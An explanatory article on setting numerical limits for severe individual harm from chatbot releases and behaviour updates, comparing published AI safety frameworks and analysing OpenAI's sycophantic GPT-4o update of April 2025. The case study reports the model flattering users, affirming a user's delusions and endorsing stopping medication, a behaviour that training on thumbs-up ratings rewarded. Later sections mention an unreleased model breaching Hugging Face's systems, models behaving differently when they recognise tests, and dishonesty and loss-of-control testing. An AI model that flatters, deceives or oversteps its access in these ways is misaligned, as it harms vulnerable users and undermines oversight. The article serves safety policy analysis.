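# Explicit limits on tolerable harm in decisions to release and update AI models

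## What a tolerable-harm threshold is

A tolerable-harm threshold is a stated limit on how much harm, or what rate of harm, the release of an AI model may cause before its developer must block, change or withdraw it. Many times a year, companies that run large chatbots face a decision to which such a limit would apply. A company has a new model, or a new version of an old one, and most people who try it like it. But there is also reason to think it will severely harm a few of them, for instance by encouraging someone who is thinking about suicide or by confirming a delusion. Nobody can identify those few beforehand, so withholding the model to protect them would also deprive most users of something useful.

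OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced this choice in April 2025. It had prepared an update that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that the model tended to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or their own interests. The automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it a few days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of the decision, gives no estimate of how many users the update might harm and no maximum number that would have been acceptable.

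The word "tolerable" has a settled meaning in safety regulation. A society tolerates a risk when it is willing to live with it for some benefit and trusts that somebody is controlling it properly, though individuals may still object to bearing it. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), states that "'tolerable' does not mean 'acceptable'". A company that set a tolerable rate of suicides would therefore not be calling any suicide acceptable.

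### One person at a time, or many at once

Severe individual harm means death, serious injury or a grave mental health crisis suffered by one person. Mass harm, which most company safety frameworks call catastrophic or systemic, means a single event with many deaths or very large damage. HSE similarly distinguishes people's concern about what a hazard may do to them personally from "societal risk", the risk of several deaths in one event.

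The distinction matters because almost all the published definitions fall on one side of it. OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set lower thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). A chatbot that contributed to a hundred suicides in a year through unconnected conversations could fall outside all of these definitions.

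### The five parts of an explicit limit

An explicit limit must specify the harm it covers, the unit of exposure (a user, a conversation, a year of use), the maximum rate allowed, the way to measure it, and the action that follows a breach. Under a hypothetical limit, a chatbot may cause no more than one additional suicide, or suicide attempt that needs hospital treatment, per 20 million users per year. A panel of outside clinicians estimates the rate every quarter from sampled conversations and reported cases. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the company returns to the previous version within 48 hours.

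A threshold's unit is easy to overlook, but it affects how much harm the threshold permits. If the average user holds 200 conversations a year, a limit of "one per 20 million conversations" permits 200 times as much harm as "one per 20 million users per year".

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for weighing the costs and risks of deployed language models, sets a separate limit on the probability of each class of critical failure. It applies these limits outside its trade-off between usefulness and money, so a very useful system is not allowed a higher probability of severe harm.

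*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a method for turning test evidence into deployment decisions, requires the evaluator to set the maximum tolerable rate before the test. A team that had already seen the results could always choose a maximum to fit them. The system passes only if the upper confidence bound, roughly the highest rate still compatible with the results, is at or below that maximum.

### Neighbouring kinds of threshold

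A risk threshold is a limit expressed as the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example in which the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a unit of time, so the limit becomes probability times severity per year. A numerical limit on severe individual harm is also a risk threshold. Its severity is one person's death or injury, and it uses a rate instead of a probability.

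AI companies mostly use capability thresholds rather than tolerable-harm thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen. It stands in for a direct estimate of risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, concedes in its *Issue Brief* (2025) on the subject that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society. It says capability thresholds are preferred because they are easier to measure, as AI lacks the historical data and well-understood failures that aviation regulators use to derive their figures. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found capability thresholds still in general use and judged them a poor fit for risks that do not show up in a model's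 performance.

The risk of severe harm to individuals seems to depend on how often a model behaves harmfully rather than on whether it has a rare ability. For example, a model needs no rare ability to agree with a deluded user, and a more capable model may do so less often.

Companies also test models against a pass mark, the score a model needs to get through a check before release, known as a launch gate. The score is usually a proxy measure, such as the share of bad answers in a test, that stands in for harm nobody can count directly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 standard safety tests and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones. The paper also points out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily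 halve the harm it does. A pass mark of 99% may be strict or lax, depending on what happens to people after the other 1% of answers.

### How a model reaches users, and how it changes afterwards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, divides development into stages. In pre-training, developers expose a model to vast amounts of text and other data over weeks or months. In post-training, they refine its behaviour. They then build it into a product with filters and an interface, release it, and continue to monitor and update it.

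A model's personality and tone come largely from post-training, which OpenAI describes as two steps. First, the company trains the model on examples of ideal responses. Then the model writes many responses, the company scores them using a set of reward signals (correctness, safety, and whether users like them), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Changing the signals or their relative weights changes the model's character.

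Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experts talk to the model, checks it against a safety bar, and gives it to a small number of users to see whether they prefer it. With a major new model, it also publishes a system card, which reports the safety tests. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict risk in real use, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Scale is one of several causes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) explains that users often send a model orders of magnitude more queries than testers did, so a response too rare to appear in testing can still appear after release.

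A behaviour update changes a deployed model's tone, personality or habits, often without a new model name. OpenAI made five major behaviour updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Some changes need no training. In April 2025, OpenAI first tried to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It then withdrew the update and restored the earlier version. This rollback took about 24 hours and was possible because OpenAI runs the model on its own computers. Developers cannot recall a model once they have let the public download its weights, the numbers that make it up.

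Updates complicate any limit on tolerable harm because, as Abbas and colleagues warn, they can silently alter behaviour that the developer had already validated. A company that applied its limit only to new models would miss much of what its users encounter.

### From a limit on harm to a limit on bad responses

Four quantities determine how many severe harms a company should expect from a model in a year:

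**Expected harms per year = N × e × f × c**

N is the number of users, and e is the share of them who reach a dangerous situation in a year, such as a conversation about their own suicidal intentions. The next factor, f, is the chance that the model then responds badly. The last factor, c, is the chance that a bad response causes severe harm that would not otherwise have happened. To estimate e, researchers start from prevalence, the share of users or messages that show a given sign in a given period.

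Earlier work has used the elements of this product. Srivastava multiplies the probability of a failure by the probability that the failure leads to harm and by the severity of the harm. Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate in a test by how common such requests are in real use, which is the step from f to e. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. The definition of c already includes that subtraction, through the words "would not otherwise have happened".

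Take some invented numbers. A chatbot has 200 million users, 1% of them reach a dangerous situation in a year, the model responds badly in 2% of those situations, and one bad response in 1,000 causes severe harm. Two million people are then at risk, 40,000 of them get a bad response, and 40 suffer severe harm that they would otherwise have escaped. Suppose that the company is prepared to tolerate no more than 10 such harms a year. Dividing that limit by the other three factors gives the highest permissible value of f:

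**f ≤ 10 ÷ (200,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001) = 0.005**

The model may respond badly in at most 0.5% of dangerous situations, so with a rate of 2% it is not fit for release. The limit on harm has become a pass mark of 99.5% good responses on a test that resembles those situations. Scores of 98% and 99.5% look similar, but here the first means 40 harms and the second means 10. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes the same effect. It multiplies a measured failure rate by the number of queries, and models with comparable scores may then differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures.

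The result depends on c, which is probably the hardest input to know. The same limit requires f to stay below 0.05% if one bad response in 100 causes severe harm, but allows an f of up to 5% if only one in 10,000 does, in which case the model passes as it is. A company that knows c only to within a factor of ten either way could defend maximum values of f that differ by a factor of 100.

A company can limit either the total number of harms or the rate per user. Ten harms among 200 million users is a rate of one per 20 million. If the number of users doubles, keeping the total at ten requires f to fall to 0.25%, while keeping the rate the same leaves f unchanged and allows the total to rise to 20.

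People in a crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours, so f has to describe the whole situation. A test of single replies can badly understate it. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being bad, a conversation with 50 replies would contain at least one bad reply about 64% of the time.

"Badly" also needs a definition. In the stress tests just mentioned, one model, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish in about 6% of its responses. Another, Gemma, produced almost none but failed to refuse in about 14%. Which model did worse depends on what counts as a failure. Srivastava adds that a system can cause harm without any technical failure, while doing exactly what its designers intended. A warm, agreeable reply may meet every written requirement and still harm a vulnerable person. The formula does not account for that harm if f excludes such replies.

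The harm a behaviour update adds depends on how much it raises f. In the example, an update that raised f from 0.5% to 2% would add 30 expected harms a year, or fewer than one if the company rolled it back within a week. Comparing each version only with the last can lead to what Ziosi and colleagues describe as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the baseline shifts with every release and the absolute level of risk rises unnoticed. Five updates that each add two expected harms a year would use up the limit of 10, even though none looked alarming compared with the previous version.

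### Limits that nobody states

Now suppose the same company sets no limit and releases the model at f = 2%. It has still accepted about 40 expected harms a year, even if nobody calculated that number. The implied limit is zero only if the model adds no severe harm or the company doesn't release it. A pass mark also implies a limit. Campos and colleagues describe a three-way relationship between the tolerable risk, the measured danger of a model and the required strength of its safeguards, in which fixing any two determines the third. In the example, a company that requires 98% good responses has, given the other three factors, set the tolerable number of harms at about 40 a year.

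SaferAI, the organisation behind that framework, says in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that companies that define a capability threshold are picking an implicit risk tolerance "whether they realize it or not". It describes a kind of conversation its staff have often had. One person thinks a set of safeguards is too weak because a disaster with more than a million deaths remains quite likely. The other puts the chance at about 5%. The first asks whether 5% is acceptable, and the second says yes. They disagree about how much risk to accept, which further testing of the model could not settle.

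An implicit limit is weaker than a stated one. A company that releases a model with no estimate of e or c shows that it is willing to release without knowing the number, so it would be unfair to say it has chosen 40. A single release also doesn't show where the company would have stopped, since it might have gone ahead at 80 as well. Outsiders know even less, and Campos and colleagues call tolerances of this kind "illegible to most third-parties". The Frontier Model Forum, speaking for the industry, accepts that without predefined thresholds decisions may become "more ad hoc". One team could hold back an update that would cause 15 severe harms a year while another team at the same company shipped one that would cause 40, and neither would have any way of noticing the inconsistency.

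## What published safety frameworks set limits on

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company describes the dangers that could delay or stop a model and what the company would do about them. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all deal with mass harm, but none sets a limit on severe individual harm. Even for mass harm, they rarely contain a tolerable-harm threshold. They describe the size of a disaster and the model abilities that might lead to one. The companies promise to keep the risk acceptable without saying what probability would be acceptable. xAI, a partial exception, published two numbers that a model had to meet before release, but dropped both within a year.

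OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own rules for the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released in May, explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic, which develops Claude, released version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July. xAI, which develops Grok, has issued three versions of its framework: xAI (2025) in August, xAI (2025) in December and xAI (2026) the following June.

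### How large the harm must be

| Framework | Harm it is aimed at | Published number that a release must meet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | None |
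| Anthropic, July 2026 | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Particularly more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries; dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test called MASK |
| xAI, December 2025 | Particularly more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | The same two numbers |
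| xAI, June 2026 | Severe or systemic harm, with no figure | None |

The definitions differ even within one company. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a systemic risk in OpenAI's governance framework but fall far short of "severe harm" in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it set the Preparedness Framework's threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. The companies therefore work on harm to individuals, but outside the documents where they commit to thresholds.

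OpenAI's governance framework counts only deaths "arising from a single incident", and this restriction matters more than the number 50. If a chatbot contributed to a thousand suicides in a year, in unconnected conversations, the total would be 20 times the number in the definition, but each death would be a separate incident. If the chatbot had 200 million users, the rate would be one death per 200,000 users per year, a hundred times the hypothetical limit of one per 20 million in the previous section. OpenAI could still accurately report that no incident had come near 50 deaths.

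A thousand separate deaths might still count as a systemic risk, because OpenAI says that systemic risk "includes" incidents of this size, not that it is limited to them. But the company derives only four categories of risk from this definition: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. A chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal user does not obviously belong in any of them.

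One could also count a faulty update as the single incident, so that an update that pushed hundreds of people into a crisis within a week would be one event with hundreds of victims. OpenAI's wording may permit this reading, but California's probably does not. As xAI quotes the statute, the incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Agreeing with a deluded user is hard to fit into any of these categories.

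The published frameworks contain rules for single disasters but not for small harms that recur. The two arguably need different rules, because a company can observe small harms as they recur and correct the model, while an engineered pandemic may leave no opportunity to correct anything. But this difference doesn't justify having no rules for small harms.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a risk under its Preparedness Framework only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI says that a framework from Meta partly informed these criteria. The harm from a chatbot that encourages suicide does not meet several of them, and its size may not be the most important reason it is excluded.

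The risk is plausible, since one can describe how a conversation might lead to a death. It might also be severe. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people and, unlike the governance framework, does not require that the harm occur in one incident. Several thousand separate suicides, counted together, would meet that definition.

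The other criteria are harder to satisfy. OpenAI uses "measurable" to mean that it can test for capabilities that closely track the potential for harm, and harm to a vulnerable user does not seem to track capability closely. It uses "net new" to mean that the outcome was not possible, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. Suicide and psychosis existed in 2021, although one could argue that a tireless companion that agrees with everything did not. A death is irremediable, but a delusion that builds over months is not instantaneous and may respond to treatment.

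OpenAI designed its framework's criteria for new abilities that make sudden disasters possible. Lowering the number of deaths in the definition would not bring individual harm into the framework, because a common ability that harms people slowly would still fail most of the criteria.

### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI did track one risk that works through conversation, persuasion, until it removed it from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said that such risks did not fit the criteria for inclusion and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead handle persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also said it would continue to study how models persuade and relate to people, including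 the effects on people's emotional well-being.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, collected reactions to OpenAI's decision to downgrade persuasion as a risk. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution, objected that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous to individuals", such as children or people who know little about AI. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously thought the decision reasonable, saying that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and is a more ambiguous danger than help with a biological weapon. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, complained more broadly that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key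 risk areas.

Radsch's objection is the one that concerns harm to individuals, but the old persuasion category probably would not have prevented much of it. As Goldman and Kahn describe it, OpenAI stopped testing for a model's capacity to change minds, for example in an election or a propaganda campaign. A sycophantic model mostly confirms what the user already thinks, so a test of political persuasion would probably have missed the problem with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released in the same month that it removed the category. Still, the removal left the framework without a category in which OpenAI might have developed a test for conversational harm.

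The subject has since returned as harmful manipulation, which the EU's code of practice treats as a systemic risk. OpenAI therefore lists it in the governance framework and defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" through such things as influence operations and election interference. For the other three categories, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm and sorts models into tiers. It has no tiers yet for manipulation and has not published any level of it that would hold back a model. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before it.

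xAI added harmful manipulation in June 2026, defining it as the misuse of a manipulative model in ways that could result in "large scale harm". Google DeepMind did so earlier. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has a "critical capability level", its term for a capability threshold, for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm on a large scale. It calls for a review of the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the external launch of a model that has reached such a level.

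All of these definitions concern manipulation at scale, and most concern somebody using the model to manipulate others. They do not cover a chatbot that draws one lonely user into a delusion with nobody directing it. Under xAI's newest framework, the information the company may gather includes research on how models affect "natural persons, including vulnerable groups", which could cover such a case, but the framework sets no threshold for the findings.

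### What follows when a model crosses a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds in each category it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps people with only basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole engineering process for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

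OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not say how low a probability makes a risk small enough. The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also noted that OpenAI had left out the details of its capability tests and had not worked out its response to Critical models. The framework's thresholds include some numbers, but they measure abilities. For example, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it helps to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Anthropic has a comparable threshold for AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. Neither company publishes a maximum acceptable probability of disaster.

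Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that a threshold can stop work without such a number. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and many Astra workloads stayed paused until they could meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company designated Astra as its first Critical model.

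Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, and OpenAI gave this as a second reason for slowing down. Some Astra training continued under the new security rules. Still, OpenAI had written down in advance what would count as too dangerous, and it stopped expensive work when a model seemed to match that description. No comparable rule exists for a model that seems to be harming users one at a time.

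OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework as a result. The changes it announced in August concern monitoring, alignment during training, and computer security. They do not include limits on harm to individual users. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

OpenAI's governance framework says that if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model until further measures have reduced that risk. OpenAI also documents why it considers the risk acceptable and what could undermine that judgement. This resembles a tolerable-harm threshold, but the framework does not specify the acceptable level. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has followed the rule, because any model it releases is by definition one whose risk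 it found acceptable.

### Limits that depend on benefits and competitors

Anthropic's commitment was stronger in earlier versions of its policy, which promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. In version 3, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following those recommendations if other developers did not. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe.

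Under the recommendations, a developer should, for the most part, give a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. When one of Anthropic's own models crosses a threshold, the company applies its planned safeguards and discusses the remaining risk in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks and, if so, why. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve.

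In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed Anthropic's reports because they make the company more transparent, but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. On balance, GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep. It worried, however, that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

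Anthropic's procedure weighs a model's risks against its benefits, whereas Abbas and colleagues propose fixed ceilings on harm. Weighing the two is a sensible approach to a chatbot that helps many people and harms a few, but Anthropic's procedure could permit almost any level of risk if the model were useful enough and the company explained its reasoning in public.

OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change will not meaningfully raise overall risk. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, told *Fortune* that the "race to the bottom is speeding up".

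The argument for such clauses is much weaker for individual harm. When many actors could release the same dangerous knowledge, one company's restraint may prevent little. But when a person dies after months of conversation with one company's chatbot, the existence of a worse chatbot elsewhere does not make the death less preventable. A company could therefore keep a fixed limit on individual harm even if it thought a fixed limit on catastrophic risk was futile.

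### Changes of personality

The frameworks also barely address behaviour updates. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to a new or updated model if the model could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. When OpenAI fine-tunes (further trains) a model that was below the High capability threshold, it ordinarily requires no additional safety measures unless it suspects a significant increase in capability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models and accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad on the whole to see the framework updated.

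Making a chatbot more flattering does not make it more capable, so the change would probably go unnoticed under these rules. The same is true at Anthropic, which promises a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. OpenAI, in its governance framework, and xAI both say that releasing an updated model may trigger a lighter evaluation, but that evaluation would be for systemic risks. None of these procedures would detect an increase in the rate of bad responses to suicidal users, say from 0.5% to 2% as in the earlier example.

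### xAI's two numbers

In August 2025, xAI published what it called "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. xAI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had developed an internal set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI could release a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. For the risk of losing control over a model, xAI used MASK, a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2.

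Both numbers limit only f, the chance of a bad response in the formula from the previous section. xAI did not estimate how many people would ask restricted questions, or how likely an answer was to help someone kill more than a hundred people. Without those estimates, nobody can tell whether 1 in 20 is strict or lax. A model that knows little virology could answer every restricted question and do little damage, while one that knows a great deal might be dangerous even if it answered only 1 in 1,000.

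The first number looks even weaker when users can try repeatedly, because a rate per question is a poor guide to whether a determined attacker will eventually succeed. If a system answered exactly 5% of restricted questions, and each rewording had an independent 5% chance of success, a user would have a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts. This is only an illustration, since real attempts are not independent and xAI can block accounts.

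The second number is harder to defend, because it would allow the release of a model that lied in 49% of the cases in MASK. The test is also only loosely connected to the risk it was supposed to limit, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. A model that lies because somebody has pressured it to may simply be too obedient, so it could fail the test badly and still be quite easy to control. A low score is probably a good sign, since a model that deceives readily would be harder to oversee, but a model with a low score could still resist being shut down.

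xAI admitted that realistic evaluations were hard to construct and that a model might behave differently if it recognised a test. It also measured sycophancy, and cited OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode when explaining why. This was the behaviour on its list most closely connected with harm to individual users. But xAI treated it as a possible contributor to loss of control and set no pass mark for it.

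The December 2025 version kept both numbers. In it, xAI replaced its own figure of 100 deaths with California's definition of the size of the harm, and repeated its promise to add thresholds for other tests. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 contains neither number. xAI now says that it applies acceptance criteria to each systemic risk, with a margin of security, and that these must be met before public release, but it does not say what the criteria are. Two consecutive sentences on how xAI judges the remaining risk are identical to sentences in the governance framework that OpenAI had published a month earlier.

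xAI seems to have rewritten its framework to fit the EU's code of practice, from which it took its terminology and list of risks. The company may still use the old numerical limits internally. If those limits had as little to do with catastrophe as they appear to, dropping them did not make anyone much less safe. But MASK is public, so anyone with access to Grok could have run it and compared the result with the old limit, whereas the June version contains nothing that outsiders can check in this way.

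### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible for doing so. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52%.

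Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. That includes xAI, whose two numbers were in force at the time, though its low score makes sense if a tolerance has to refer to harm. Under criteria that count a quantified tolerance as good practice, companies that use capability thresholds score lower, and most of the industry prefers such thresholds for the reasons the Frontier Model Forum gives. The scores are therefore better evidence of what the frameworks leave out than of how dangerous the companies' models are. They also concern tolerance for catastrophes, the subject these companies' published commitments cover most.

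## The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 and other reversals

A company that publishes no limit on harm to individual users still has to decide whether each behaviour update is good enough to release. OpenAI's release of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented decision of this kind, because the company explained its reasoning within days and journalists later interviewed dozens of its employees. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy at the time.

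### How training produced flattery

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes to the training process separately and then combining them. The April changes included new ways of using customer feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

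The most important change was probably that OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses as a new reward signal in reinforcement learning. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer more agreeable answers, so the new signal also rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

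This can happen even if the primary signal itself does not change. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the frank answer scores higher overall, at 7.2 to 5.8. If the primary signal's weight falls to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.4 to 5.6, and training makes flattery more likely.

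In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records whether somebody liked one answer, which doesn't measure how that person is doing after a month of such answers. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

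### What each check could detect

OpenAI ran several checks on the finished candidate. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts without any users, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The behavioural evaluations generally looked good.

OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health. For its most advanced models, it added red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and tests for catastrophic risks. It measured invented facts and deception too, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a release. A person slipping into a delusion is not malicious and may never mention health, so a model could pass all these tests and still tell them the delusion is true.

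Experienced staff then talked to the candidate in spot checks that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Testers judge whether a model feels helpful and respectful and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. The Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy, and employees had been discussing the risk for a while, but OpenAI had not made sycophancy an explicit part of these checks. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

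Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and users seemed to like the new model. This was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted those ratings as a sign of quality. Flattery that earned thumbs-up ratings in training would also have improved the model's results in the test.

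### The decision to launch

OpenAI has said it had to decide whether to withhold the update, despite positive test results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. A week later, OpenAI called this the wrong decision and said the testers had noticed something its other measurements had missed.

The decision was harder at the time than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI could not tell from "slightly off" who might get hurt or how badly, and a company that shelved every update an experienced tester disliked would probably release very few. But OpenAI could have kept the update and delayed its release for a few days to find out what the testers had noticed.

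Outsiders still know little about how OpenAI made the decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technology officials, asked who authorised the release, how the update scored on the company's safety measures and what score it needed. OpenAI had not published the benchmarks it used to decide when a model was ready.

### From rollout to rollback

By OpenAI's account, events moved quickly:

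- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began to release the update, and finished the next day.
- **Saturday and Sunday:** Staff monitored early use and user feedback. By Sunday it was clear to them that the model was not behaving as they had expected.
- **Late on Sunday 27 April:** OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new faults.
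- **Friday 2 May:** It published its longer account of what had gone wrong.

Users posted examples of sycophantic replies online. According to Georgetown Law, ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick and endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. When another user claimed to have stopped medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, the model replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. A third user said that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT had begun to insist they were a messenger from God. Some of these users may have been baiting the model, and the examples don't show how often it wrote such things to people who believed them.

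### What employees told journalists

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Its account of the internal debate comes from a few of them and is less flattering to OpenAI than the company's own account.

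Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. The favourite was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it every day. OpenAI's account mentions "usage patterns" but not the rate of daily return, which had become an important measure for the company by then.

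The return rate is a poor safety signal because a user with a growing delusion may come back for hours every day, which would count as a success. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Their troubles may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it, but either way a rise in daily use was not evidence that users were well.

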